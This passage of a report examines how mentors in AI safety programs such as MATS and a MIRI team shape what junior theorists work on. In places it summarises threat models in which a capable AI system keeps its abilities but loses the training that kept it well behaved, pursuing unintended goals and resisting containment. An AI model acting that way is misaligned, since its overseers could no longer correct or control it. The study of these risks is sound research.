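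MATS also followed up with 18 people about five months after the 2024 extension, and four of them (22%) were pursuing doctorates. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* is written partly for people who have just finished a program like MATS without a firm plan, and argues that a doctorate is often better than independent research.

Universities have recently opened more places in AI safety theory, though mostly in subjects related to agent foundations rather than in agent foundations itself. In 2025, Aaronson's *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* invited applications for doctoral and postdoctoral places at the University of Texas at Austin. His group planned to study explanations of neural networks, hidden backdoors in them, and their behavior on unfamiliar data. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists the grant for this work at $1.65 million over three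 years. The Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto, advertised two-year postdocs for 2026 with PrincInt, which runs AI safety fellowships. The postdocs are in the mathematics of interpretability and pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, does work close to agent foundations. Wyeth studies how an ideal reasoner should make a series of decisions. The computer scientist Ming Li supervises the doctorate, and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, is an adviser. Wyeth is also a founder of AIXI Labs, which has taken on research fellows to work on agent foundations and reinforcement learning theory. AIXI Labs plans to focus more on experiments from its next fellowship round.

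## What happened when trainees joined a theorist's team at MIRI?

A few newcomers have had far more time with a senior theorist than a short program allows. In September 2022, Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa began working at MIRI with Nate Soares as a loose mentor. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined them from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen, who led AI Safety Camp's soft optimization team, joined in May. MATS counted the group as one of three teams or organizations its alumni had started.

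The project lasted about a year and is unusually well documented. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a long written dialogue in which Kwa and three teammates describe what happened, with a reply from Soares at the end. Lucassen and Larsen did not take part in the dialogue.

### From the sharp left turn to the nature of thinking

The team first tried to characterize what Soares calls the sharp left turn. In this scenario, an AI system's abilities carry over to new kinds of problems, but whatever made it behave well does not. For example, developers might train a system to follow their rules while it does office work. If it later became able to invent new technology, it might pursue a goal they never intended, and their training might no longer restrain it in this new work.

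Barnett remembers asking how various plans for aligning AI would fail in a sharp left turn, and how to avoid those failures. The team thought it might eventually write something like *Risks from Learned Optimization* on the subject. It kept ruling out proposals because a capable system can examine and change its own reasoning, and because the concepts that define the system's goal may stop meaning what its designers intended.

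Soares thought people had to understand cognition before they could foresee such failures. As the team tried to learn his view, its aim shifted to understanding how an ideal goal-directed agent would think. Most of the time, team members examined a problem, decided it was intractable or not what they really wanted, and dropped it after a few days to a few months.

Gillen described one fairly typical line of work, which began with a search for the simplest agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal means. One candidate modeled the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Suppose its goal is a warm room, and it replaces a crude link between "heater on" and "room temperature" with a detailed model of fuel, fans and drafts. The temperature variable remains, so the goal still refers to the same thing.

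Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Suppose the heater has a 50% chance of working. Switching it on is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, while lighting a smoky fire is worth 0.7 either way. The agent would light the fire. It would do better to check the heater first, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. But to calculate that number, the agent has to predict that it will use the heater if the heater works and light the fire otherwise, so it needs a model of its own future planning.

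This led the team to problems MIRI had already studied under the names Vingean reflection and logical induction. Gillen respected that work much more afterwards, but said the team had found nothing new to other people and had left plenty of problems unfixed. A student in an established subject might have met the same ideas in a textbook, but people who have run into a problem themselves usually understand much better why anyone wanted a solution.

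### Four hours a day, one week in six

Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day during one week out of every six. Assuming a five-day week, that averages a little over three hours a week, close to the three hours, including group meetings, that Abram Demski's trainees get at MATS. One participant in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, a collection of comments that moderators moved from below the dialogue, put Soares's total at more than 200 hours. That is about as much as a doctoral student with a weekly meeting gets in five years, although several people shared Soares's time.

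The team had enough supervision overall, but the gaps were long enough that anyone who set off in a bad direction just after one of Soares's weeks could continue for five weeks before he saw it. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would be a greater burden on him. The team could write to him between visits, but this turned out to be less useful than talking. Barnett thought they had often lost several months on things Soares did not consider promising, and that they could have avoided this.

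### Working on two intuitions at once

Soares mainly wanted to teach what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means turning a vague puzzle into something precise enough to work on. According to Kwa, a big part of Soares's method was to find one intuition that something is possible and another that it is impossible, then work through concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the two no longer conflict.

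Kwa suggested a puzzle about rockets as an example. Hydrogen and oxygen release the most energy per kilogram of propellant when an engine burns eight kilograms of oxygen with each kilogram of hydrogen, which uses up both. With only four kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of hydrogen, they release about 10% less. Yet this second mixture produces faster exhaust, which seems impossible.

Readers worked out most of the answer in the comments. The eight-to-one mixture burns so hot that some of the water it produces breaks apart again, which uses up energy. In the four-to-one mixture, about half of the exhaust molecules are leftover hydrogen, which is much lighter than water, and at a given temperature a lighter gas leaves the nozzle faster. Neither intuition was stupid, and following up the conflict between them exposed an unstated, mistaken assumption that the engine turns the same share of energy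 into motion in both cases.

The team practiced on the problem of free will. In the example, Asher drives past a cliff and doesn't swerve off it. Asher felt able to swerve, but if the universe is deterministic, Asher could not have done so. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could", which can refer either to Asher's feeling or to what happens when the universe runs forward.

Kwa later explained that that answer is unsatisfying because it makes each intuition correct under its own definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. Someone who held on to both intuitions might ask what it means for a deterministic agent to compare several actions when it will take only one. That question leads into decision theory, where MIRI did some of its best-known work.

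Kwa became fairly good at analyzing a pair of intuitions but never learned how to find a promising pair. The pairs teammates offered seemed to Kwa either "dumb or inscrutable". Hebbar, who was more comfortable with open-ended problems, plausibly suggested that working on a problem before it is formal depends on having a particular intuition, so one person may understand the problem well enough to make progress but be unable to pass that understanding on. If so, a mentor can't simply teach the most important part of the job.

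### What Kwa thought went wrong

Kwa was underwhelmed by the team's output and found the process frustrating, though he learned to think more concretely about cognition. By about March 2023, he had concluded that the project was not producing enough concrete problems, and he went part-time. When the team abandoned a direction, it was usually because the direction was intractable or irrelevant, and Kwa felt they learned very little from doing so. The team struggled partly because it was inexperienced. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience.

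Kwa also asked Soares which projects he would approve of outside the main direction, and they came up with two. One was to build a system with understandable workings that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks copy a style from one piece of content to another. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either and had only meant that they might not be useless if Kwa felt drawn to them.

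Secrecy made it harder to get help elsewhere. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about how AI works from the team because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more capable. He saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought the team could do good work without them if its members were good at research, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. The team also needed his approval to pass on what he did share. Since its whole purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, members found it hard to say which of their ideas came from him. Every proposal to share something could start a long conversation about where each part had come from, so they tended not to share anything.

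In a comment, Kwa later gave very rough estimates of the danger. He saw a 15% chance that this way of thinking would help people build more capable AI. If it would, he put the chance of its spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if members talked to lots of people. The overall chance of harm was therefore about 2% with caution and 7.5% without it. Earlier he would have used 45% for the first number, which would triple both results. Caution was defensible on those figures, but it delayed useful criticism. When the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. His main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for there to be many easy discoveries left.

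Kwa was also reluctant to disagree with Soares, who became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken. Kwa feared that Soares would despair and stop talking to him if he raised all his disagreements. Kwa found many of Soares's analogies unhelpful. When the team proposed training an AI to have some desirable property, Soares objected that it might learn the property badly. Soares compared this to training Kwa to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, which would not enable Kwa to beat grandmasters. The objection is good, but students need to feel free to say when they can't follow an analogy.

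### Soares's reply

In his reply, Soares said he had only skimmed the dialogue and mainly thought it lacked context. As he recalled, he had never offered to be a mentor. Hebbar had asked his opinion of some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn. The arguments didn't convince Soares, but he saw more concrete thinking in them than he usually came across. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends.

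Soares was happy to fund the project but reluctant to give it much of his attention. Hebbar proposed that they settle for occasional attention, and they tried this, which Soares called a "sad/grudging shot". Soares thought this explained many of the project's flaws, which would otherwise look like needless mistakes. He also did not think his own hopes had driven the project.

Soares also remembered the dispute over concrete problems differently. In his account, Kwa often asked how to learn these abstract skills by studying the weights of a small language model, and Soares wished that were possible. When Kwa asked whether some artificial project would work, Soares couldn't see how, but told him to try it if he felt he had something to learn. Following one's curiosity and learning from the results was part of the method Soares wanted to teach. Kwa tried and said it felt fake. Soares answered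 that if he could see a way to solve alignment through such experiments, he would be doing them himself. He said this might convey his sense that something was missing.

His account of how the project started is convincing, and it fits Kwa's explanation that he joined because Hebbar impressed him, even though Soares had warned that he would have little time. It is a weaker defense of what happened afterwards. With so little contact, the team needed clear instructions, but Barnett thought Soares had held back his view of the goal, either to test the team's research taste or because he believed that telling people what to do goes badly.

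In the separate discussion, Soares accepted that working with him could be hard on people. He said an onlooker would have described him in the team's meetings as sad and pained, speaking quietly and seeming not to expect any of it to work. He said he felt despair, not anger. Elsewhere in the comments, he said the team's duty of confidentiality was to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgment, not to him, and that he had tried to tell everyone this. Kwa had understood the rule differently, so some of the secrecy may have been a misunderstanding.

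### Was it the mentor or the subject?

Other members of the team had a much better experience than Kwa. Gillen reported learning more in six months than at any other time in life, and called the guidance on research methods in the last few months "incredibly valuable". Soares looked at the team's work, pointed out when it was going wrong, and taught members to recognize the signs. Gillen found Kwa's complaint odd, because making vague problems concrete was the skill they were there to learn. Kwa replied that people learn best when they succeed at least half the time, and that the team succeeded far less often.

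Hebbar was still excited about a research direction he had started around the end of June, and said it would not have happened without Soares. Barnett's view was somewhere between Kwa's and Gillen's. Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress and found the conversations uncomfortable, but felt much more able to see why a proposal for aligning AI would fail.

Timing probably explains some of the difference. Barnett thought that around June 2023 the team finally understood what Soares wanted and began learning more of his specific methods. Gillen arrived only in May and so missed most of the confused period, while Kwa went part-time before it ended. This suggests that much of the early trouble came from this mentor and this arrangement, and that other teams could avoid it. Some remedies are simple, such as giving juniors someone besides the mentor to turn to, as MATS does. MIRI later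 hired a research manager, who announced internal reforms in response to complaints about Soares from this team and others.

Better management would not have made the subject less difficult. Gillen was happy with the mentoring but said that most directions led nowhere useful and that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Gillen estimated that communication problems slowed the team by about a factor of two. If that is right, perfect communication could have given them two years' progress in one year, still well short of the five years Adam Gleave thinks people need to become research leads. John Wentworth was a very different teacher, but his trainees got stuck at a similar point, when they had a definition but no claim to prove.

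Kwa did not think the team would have done better without Soares. The project was a bet on Soares's way of thinking, and without that the team would have been just another group of junior researchers in a very hard field. Kwa concluded that research experience matters a great deal, and that people in this field need much more of it to have any hope of success.

Kwa also doubted that early conceptual work was worth much investment. He pointed to biology, where John von Neumann worked out from first principles that living things must pass on information digitally but got no further. Researchers then used X-ray images to discover the structure of DNA. Kwa thought the study of neural networks might likewise need more data before it needed better concepts.

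The commenter aysja, who had studied neuroscience, strongly disagreed. Aysja wrote that neuroscientists had collected finer and finer data for a century and still barely understood the brain, because without a theory they could not tell which facts mattered. The DNA story also left out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In 1944, he reasoned that hereditary material must be stable like a crystal but must not repeat, because a repeating pattern can't carry much information. The discoverers of DNA's structure credited him with guiding their search. Aysja added that Darwin had needed more than a year to get from how breeders select animals to the idea of natural selection.

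Kwa had also claimed that with enough data anyone could easily have discovered relativity, and he withdrew this claim after aysja's reply. Hendrik Lorentz had the key equations by 1904, but it took Einstein to see what they meant. These cases are good evidence that slow conceptual work can be worth waiting for. They are weaker evidence about whether beginners should do it, since Schrödinger already had a Nobel Prize when he wrote about heredity.

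### What the team published

The team published little during the project, partly because of the secrecy. In January 2024, Gillen and Barnett published a long report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They thanked Kwa, Lucassen, Larsen and Soares for discussion and feedback, and said the views were their own and not MIRI's.

They consider AI systems that can carry out scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list in advance the steps such a project needs, so people have to specify it by its outcome, and the system has to keep finding new ways past obstacles. Gillen and Barnett argue that a system able to do this will behave roughly as if it is pursuing future outcomes. They define a purely outcome-based goal as one where knowing the future state of the world makes the actions irrelevant to judging success:

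P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

Next, they argue that developers can't reliably give such a system the right goal by rewarding good behavior, because many different goals would produce the same behavior in training. The system also has to learn new facts and skills as it works, which can take it further from the conditions its developers tested. They conclude that, by default, the system will pursue something its developers did not intend and will be hard for them to contain.

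One commenter was pleased to see the report but thought it described goals too simply. A system's goals might refer to concepts that it keeps refining with help from people, and such goals could survive a large increase in its abilities. This objection is serious because many of the team's own proposals had failed on the same problem of changing concepts. The report's argument is mostly in prose, and it offers no new theory of cognition. It is closer to the explanation the team had set out to write in 2022 of why an AI system's good behavior might not last as it becomes more capable.

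## Did the senior mentor's agenda decide what juniors worked on?

Nate Soares's team at MIRI spent most of a year trying to learn his way of thinking, so its members worked on his questions. Most trainees had a much looser tie to their mentor. If they still ended up on the mentor's subject, the mentor may have steered them there, they may have come to see the problem as the mentor did, or they may have applied to that mentor because they already liked the subject.

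### What would count as evidence?

These possibilities lead to three separate questions:

- Did the agenda set the topic during the program? To find out, compare what trainees wrote with what their mentor was working on, and with what trainees in other streams wrote.
- Did it still do so a year or more later? By then the mentor usually no longer approves the project or endorses a request for more funding, so someone who has stayed on the subject has probably made it their own.
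- Had trainees simply chosen mentors they already agreed with? This depends on what they were reading and writing before they applied.

The last question matters a lot for the other two. Suppose eight of ten trainees in a stream work on the mentor's subject. If seven of those eight were already writing about it when they applied, the mentor drew only one person to the subject, but if only two were, the mentor drew six.

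The best test would look at people whom two mentors both wanted and who ended up with one of them more or less by chance. MATS has probably had such people, but it has not published a comparison, so the evidence comes mainly from lists of forum posts.

There was certainly a lot of self-selection. In 2022, SERI had applicants answer questions set by the mentor they wanted. Richard Ngo requires no particular qualifications, but MATS tells applicants that his best candidates probably have something interesting to say about his existing work. Anyone who can do that has read his work closely and found it worthwhile.

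### Wentworth's trainees in summer 2022

John Wentworth's plan for understanding agency relies on selection theorems and natural abstractions. He discussed both in 2022 on episode 15 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, along with how bacteria find sugar and whether financial markets are agents. AI Safety Camp's modularity team also worked on selection theorems.

A natural abstraction is a short summary of a system that contains all the information about it that is relevant far away. For example, a gas's temperature matters across the room, but the exact path of each molecule doesn't. Wentworth hypothesizes that very different minds will settle on the same summaries. If so, a capable AI system should contain something close to human concepts, and researchers could look for them.

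One of his results, the telephone theorem, is about information passing along a chain. If each person in a line mishears a yes-or-no message one time in ten, the message is right only about 55% of the time after ten retellings. The theorem shows more generally that, in the limit of a very long chain, the only information about the start that survives is in quantities that each link passes on perfectly.

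LessWrong's *MATS Program* gives the titles and dates of trainees' posts but not their mentors. Some of the posts carry a line naming Wentworth. The table includes these and others from that summer that very probably came from his stream:

| Date (2022) | Post | Extends his ideas on abstraction or selection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 25 | Identification of Natural Modularity | Yes |
| July 7 | Race Along Rashomon Ridge | Partly |
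| July 24 | Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge | Partly |
| July 30 | Translating between Latent Spaces | Yes |
| August 8 | Broad Basins and Data Compression | Yes |
| August 9 | Project proposal: Testing the IBP definition of agent | No |
| August 9 | How (not) to choose a research project | No |
| August 10 | How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered? | No |
| August 16 | What Makes an Idea Understandable? | Yes |
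| August 17 | The Core of the Alignment Problem is... | No |
| August 22 | Finding Goals in the World Model | Partly |
| August 30 | Inner Alignment via Superpowers | No |
| September 8 | Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models | Yes |

Five of the 13 posts clearly extend his ideas, three partly do, and five don't. These judgments are based on subject, and someone else might classify two or three posts differently. For example, the two posts about "Rashomon Ridge" concern sets of different neural networks that perform equally well. This bears on what training selects for, but someone could be interested in it without having heard of selection theorems.

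The post on the "IBP definition of agent" is the most surprising, because IBP (infra-Bayesian physicalism) is Vanessa Kosoy's work, not Wentworth's. The team that proposed the project included Thomas Larsen, who had posted an explanation of Kosoy's ideas on May 26, around the time people were applying to MATS. His earlier reading explains the choice of topic better than Wentworth's agenda does.

Wentworth influenced how trainees worked more than these titles suggest, because his agenda was also in the exercises. One, described in *MATS Models*, was to list everything one could think of about the systems that selection processes produce in complex environments. His own list would start with modularity, subagents and natural abstractions, though he expected other people's to be quite different. He told people in other fields to substitute another topic. A comment under the post links to an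 exercise for training a "shoulder John", an imagined Wentworth who comments on one's work.

Wentworth's late-2022 program was similar. In one exercise, trainees imagined a computer that could run any program instantly and chose one of six programs to write for it. One program would find the parts of a neural network that represent human concepts, and another would work out a bacterium's goals from a detailed description of it. Both come directly from his agenda. Rohan, the trainee who kept a record of the program, could not think how to begin any of the six.

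Trainees also had room to disagree. On the first day, they paired off, argued for ten minutes about something in alignment they disagreed on, and then changed partners. In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, Rohan admitted having few opinions of the kind the exercise required. Wentworth later compared debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue against each other, to a jury trial, and he took the failings of juries as a bad sign for it. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate before giving up on it, which is about as much independence as one can expect from a newcomer after five weeks.

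Juniors sometimes influenced mentors too. For experiment week, Wentworth had trainees discuss posts by Vivek Hebbar on why training tends to find some solutions and not others. Hebbar had been a MATS trainee earlier that year.

#### A year later

Within a year of that summer, Larsen and Jeremy Gillen, another of Wentworth's trainees, had joined Soares's team and were working on his questions. Gillen was still writing about them with Peter Barnett in January 2024. The team kept running into the difficulty that an AI system's concepts may change as it learns, which is close to Wentworth's problem of ontology identification. But the team met this difficulty while working on Soares's questions, and Wentworth thinks people reach that problem from many directions.

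These two cases suggest that a mentor strongly affects the topic while the arrangement lasts, and less so afterward. The camp's modularity team is a counterexample, since its work on selection theorems was still influencing Lucius Bushnaq's group two years later. Wentworth's idea lasted longer with Bushnaq than it seems to have with some people Wentworth taught directly. Three people are far too few to establish a pattern.

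### Kosoy's trainees had to learn her mathematics first

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to develop a mathematical theory of agents that have limited computing power and learn from experience. She hopes to use the theory to prove things about alignment. The best-known part of the agenda is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. She told AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem of non-realizability in reinforcement learning.

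Non-realizability means that the truth is not among the hypotheses a learner can consider. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a list of complete descriptions of the world and updates them as evidence comes in. But the real world is bigger than the learner and may contain other learners just as complicated, so no description on the list will be exactly right. An infra-Bayesian learner can use a hypothesis that leaves part of the world unspecified. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner picks the plan with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

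For example, suppose someone knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 7 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. An infra-Bayesian judges each choice by its worst case. With a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the infra-Bayesian takes it. A Bayesian who had settled on a 20% chance of rain would expect 10 × 0.8 = 8 from leaving it at home, and so would leave it.

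This caution guarantees that, for suitable collections of hypotheses, if one of them is correct about what it describes, the learner will eventually do about as well as the best worst-case result possible under that hypothesis. The learner never needs a correct description of everything else.

Learning all this takes a long time. For her 2023-24 stream, which MATS advertised as *Agent foundations*, Kosoy wanted people who had already proved difficult original theorems and knew topology, functional analysis and the theory of computation. Applicants had to solve mathematical problems. Mentoring consisted of a weekly one-hour group video call, written discussion and detailed comments on drafts. She also gave the *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* for her winter 2024 trainees, which accompany a reading list she keeps up to date.

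At least eight posts appear both under MATS and in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*. David Matolcsi posted two of them on February 28, 2023. One, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, compared Kosoy's guarantees with those that ordinary learning theory already provided. The theorems came from Kosoy and the academic literature, and the post covered the part of the subject that Matolcsi understood best. Gergely Szucs wrote about quantum logic and helped with a post on infra-Bayesian logic. Viktoria Malyasova wrote about a kind of game with a changing population of players, and Hanna Gabor wrote about how infra-Bayesian agents might bargain.

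All four were working on Kosoy's agenda, so it determined their topics much more completely than Wentworth's had for his trainees. The mathematics probably explains this more than Kosoy's personality does. A trainee who has spent two months learning a difficult formal system will want to use it, and hardly anyone but Kosoy can supervise the result. At least one of the four also had related interests already. In April 2022, months before the winter program, Malyasova had posted about a theorem on when people's opinions converge.

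But juniors could work on an agenda without accepting it. Matolcsi's other post that day was *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. Kosoy thanked Matolcsi for the review and replied to some of its points, and the advertisement for her next stream linked to it.

In April 2023 Matolcsi followed up by arguing that infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the "monotonicity principle", and that this is a problem. Under that principle, an agent can never prefer that a computation not happen. If minds are computations, such an agent could not regard any experience, however terrible, as worse than nothing. Matolcsi could hardly have made this objection without learning the theory in detail.

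Of the four, only Szucs has a post on LessWrong's infra-Bayesian list dated more than a few months after their first post from MATS. It appeared in February 2024, just under a year after the first, and uses Kosoy's ideas to interpret quantum mechanics. In January 2025, the *Announcement* of an online course in learning theory said that Szucs had been working on Kosoy's agenda with her for the past two years. The six-week course would teach newcomers the early parts of the subject. Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford, was to give the lectures, so a former trainee would be teaching the agenda to others.

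One in four is a crude measure, because people can keep using an idea without posting about it, and Gabor's only post on the list dates from May 2024. Still, most of Kosoy's trainees don't seem to have stayed with her agenda afterwards, even though the mathematics had left them little choice of topic during training.

### Ngo asks for clarity and gets coalitions

Ngo gives his trainees much more freedom. According to MATS, he requires only that they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting, though he can mentor them better on subjects closer to his own.

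Ngo's agenda starts from the complaint that existing theories of agency handle groups of agents badly, for example when agents threaten one another, merge, or model how others model them. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* calls the principles of agency "scale-free". Ngo expects much the same principles to apply within one mind as within a society, so he thinks evidence from economics and politics can help with alignment.

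The MATS trainee Su Hyeong Lee turned part of this into mathematics with Ngo and Risi Kondor, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. In a 2025 paper, they represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and ask when several agents can combine into one that every member prefers.

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing dinner. Ana gives Italian food 90%, Thai 8% and Indian 2%, while Ben gives Italian 90%, Thai 2% and Indian 8%. Measure how well a group suits Ana by the average logarithm of Ana's own probability for whatever the group ends up choosing. Ana alone scores −0.375. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

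- Taking the ordinary average gives 90%, 5% and 5%. Ana's score falls to −0.417, and by symmetry so does Ben's.
- Logarithmic pooling multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. This gives about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. Both scores rise to −0.360.

The pool benefits both because it puts more weight on what they agree about. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never make every member strictly better off, and that no pool can if there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more, logarithmic pooling sometimes can. They also apply the theory to language models and argue that drawing out a benevolent persona also draws out an antagonistic one. In their analysis, drawing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone.

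The paper is squarely within Ngo's agenda, as is the work of Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, his trainee in early 2026. In *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, Vazquez Nuñez treats a person's selves on successive days as players in a game. In a simplified example, each day's self can earn 2, 1 or 0, and a reward tomorrow is worth 90% of the same reward today. Every self follows a strict routine that earns 1, and believes that if any self breaks it, all later selves will take 0 forever. Breaking the routine earns 2 once, while keeping it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total. So no self breaks it, although they could have had 20 by all choosing 2.

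Vazquez Nuñez points out that later selves might not carry out such a threat, and suggests that a shared identity could replace this calculation. Someone who thinks of themselves as a recovering alcoholic doesn't need to work out how tonight's drink would affect next month's willpower. Vazquez Nuñez credits Ngo with contributing significantly to the ideas, and the post's subject closely matches a project that MATS lists among those done by Ngo's trainees. That project describes past, present and future selves as players with partly conflicting interests. Another listed project uses evolutionary theory to study circuits in neural networks, and a third extends results on cooperation that build on Löb's theorem.

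These projects differ considerably, but all of them could involve parts that cooperate or compete. A mentor who imposes no topic can still end up with a stream full of his own subject, because of who applies and what everyone talks about on the two days a week he is in. Outsiders can't tell whether the applicants or the conversations mattered more.

It is also too soon to know whether the influence will last. A newer version of LessWrong's *MATS Program* lists 11 posts by Vazquez Nuñez from January to July 2026. Most of the early ones are about agents and their parts. A very popular post in May was about how Go players give up their own judgment to AI, and one in July was about whether language models can predict themselves. Vazquez Nuñez had already planned to draw more on language models, so the later topics aren't clearly a departure.

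### Demski's single question

Abram Demski's trainees choose their own topics, but the topics come from his question of when one learning process should trust another. Decision theory already has an answer for an easy case. Let p be the probability an agent will give to some claim A after learning more. The agent trusts its later judgment if

P(A | later probability of A is p) = p

If the same holds for everything relevant to a decision, and the agent's goals won't change, the agent can expect to do at least as well by leaving the decision to its later self. Demski wants to know what can replace this condition when both parties have limited computing power and one may be much more capable than the other.

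In his stream, the agenda determines the topic by design, and applicants know this before they apply. He and two students from his 2025 AI Safety Camp team kept meeting after the camp no longer required it, which suggests real interest. It is unclear whether they will still be working on trust in a few years.

### "Download but don't defer"

In May 2023, MATS replied to people who worried that programs like its own were growing the field too fast and that trainees would adopt their mentors' views without examining the assumptions. MATS said it tells trainees to "download but don't defer". They should learn their mentor's thinking well enough to use it, but not believe it just because they have learned it.

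To support this, MATS had trainees write their own research plans. Trainees usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix streams in housing and discussion groups. Seminars presented opposing views of alignment. Several trainees had changed mentors when their interests diverged, and MATS also pointed out that trainees spent far more time with one another than with their mentors.

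The policy is sensible, and the research plan is probably the best part of it, because people other than the mentor graded it. But MATS offered no measure of whether trainees deferred less, and it didn't say how many had changed mentors. Those changes suggest that trainees were free to disagree, but also that someone who wanted a different subject might need a different mentor. The mentor's endorsement also counted heavily in that summer's decisions about extensions, so a trainee who disagreed risked not getting one.

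A commenter made the opposite objection, arguing that the complaints MATS was answering conflict with each other. If a field has too many naive opinions, one cause is that beginners learn their skills and tastes from other beginners instead of from experienced people, and telling them not to defer makes this worse. If alignment research is making any progress at all, there must be people worth deferring to, at least at first. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach, and feared that mentors who thought deference was bad would hold back.

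MATS mostly agreed. It replied that it generally hadn't accepted trainees without a mentor, because a mentor's accumulated knowledge was so useful. It selected people who could absorb a mentor's views, since the field would fill up with overconfident novices repeating the same basic mistakes if nobody learned from experts. It also had trainees argue with their peers, so that they wouldn't all defer to experts and leave the field stuck in its existing approaches.

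The commenter's point applies especially to agent foundations, where no experiment will show a beginner that a definition is useless. But deference is also more dangerous there, because no experiment will correct the mentor either. Soares's team may have had the trouble the commenter feared, since Barnett thought Soares had held back his view of the goal. Matolcsi's time with Kosoy is a better model. It makes sense for a beginner to rely on an expert about what the theory says and which proofs work, and to learn the theory before deciding whether it matters.

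### What if there is no mentor's agenda?

Adam Shimi's five Refine participants had no senior researcher's agenda to follow, yet none of them produced a radically new one. This is weak evidence, from five people over three months, that mentors are not the main reason newcomers stick to existing approaches. Newcomers can also pick up an established approach from papers, as Chin Ze Shen's case showed.

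MATS trainees also had a lot in common before they met a mentor. In 2023, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on job boards, and on the two forums where most alignment researchers post. For summer 2023 it also tried Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, but at the time of its reply it hadn't seen a large influx from them. It expected applicants to know as much as someone who had completed the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. Trainees in different streams had therefore often read the same posts, including some by their future mentors.

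This may be why ideas moved so easily between streams. Callum McDougall posted about natural abstractions as a MATS trainee in December 2021, before Wentworth's summer stream. Rubi Hudson summarized a proposal of Demski's in July 2022. A long critique of the theorems behind natural abstractions, from March 2023, also appears under the MATS heading. Senior researchers also read one another's work. Wentworth took his text-file exercise from Soares, had trainees define boundaries using a post by Andrew Critch, and in 2023 offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory.

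Shimi may therefore have been right that newcomers absorb assumptions without noticing, but wrong to blame mentors so much. A program that wanted more variety would probably do better to recruit people who had never read these forums than to remove the mentors.

### Did any one person dominate?

Wentworth's agenda came closest to deciding what juniors worked on, in summer 2022. About 15 people took part in his alignment game tree exercise, and the program had only 31 trainees. Some participants may have come from other streams, but he clearly had an unusually large share of the trainees. Even so, several posts from his stream had little to do with his agenda, and one was about Kosoy's.

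By winter 2022 there were more theorists to choose from. A forum commenter later counted six mentors in that round who worked on something like the principles of agency, and they disagreed with each other a good deal. So no single mentor could have dominated the theory side of MATS, although each could still have strongly influenced a few people.

The danger has probably grown since then, because so few mentors still work on agent foundations. The same commenter found only two in a more recent round. One was Ngo, the only mentor on the winter 2027 list who plainly works on the subject. Newcomers who want to learn agent foundations at MATS that winter can avoid his view of it only by choosing a mentor who works on something else. He is unusually permissive, which helps, but his trainees will have nobody nearby who thinks agency is mainly about abstraction, learning theory or trust.

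Whoever chooses the mentors therefore has more influence on juniors' topics than any single mentor does. For example, one commenter recalled that in winter 2023-24 between a third and a half of all MATS projects were on one branch of interpretability, and worried that strong engineers were deferring to a few senior researchers about its value. MATS then reduced interpretability's share by accepting different mentors, and trainees' topics changed too.

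## Where did the trainees go afterwards?

MATS has run two large surveys of its alumni. The first was the 2024 survey in which alumni of the first four programs, from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, rated their mentors and peers. Those programs included John Wentworth's summer stream and the winter round that advertised Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy as mentors, so a fair number of the alumni had done theory. The survey had 72 respondents, 46% of the programs' alumni. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research.

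Together that makes 78% of respondents, or 56 people. About 85 alumni did not answer, so the share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The real figure is probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

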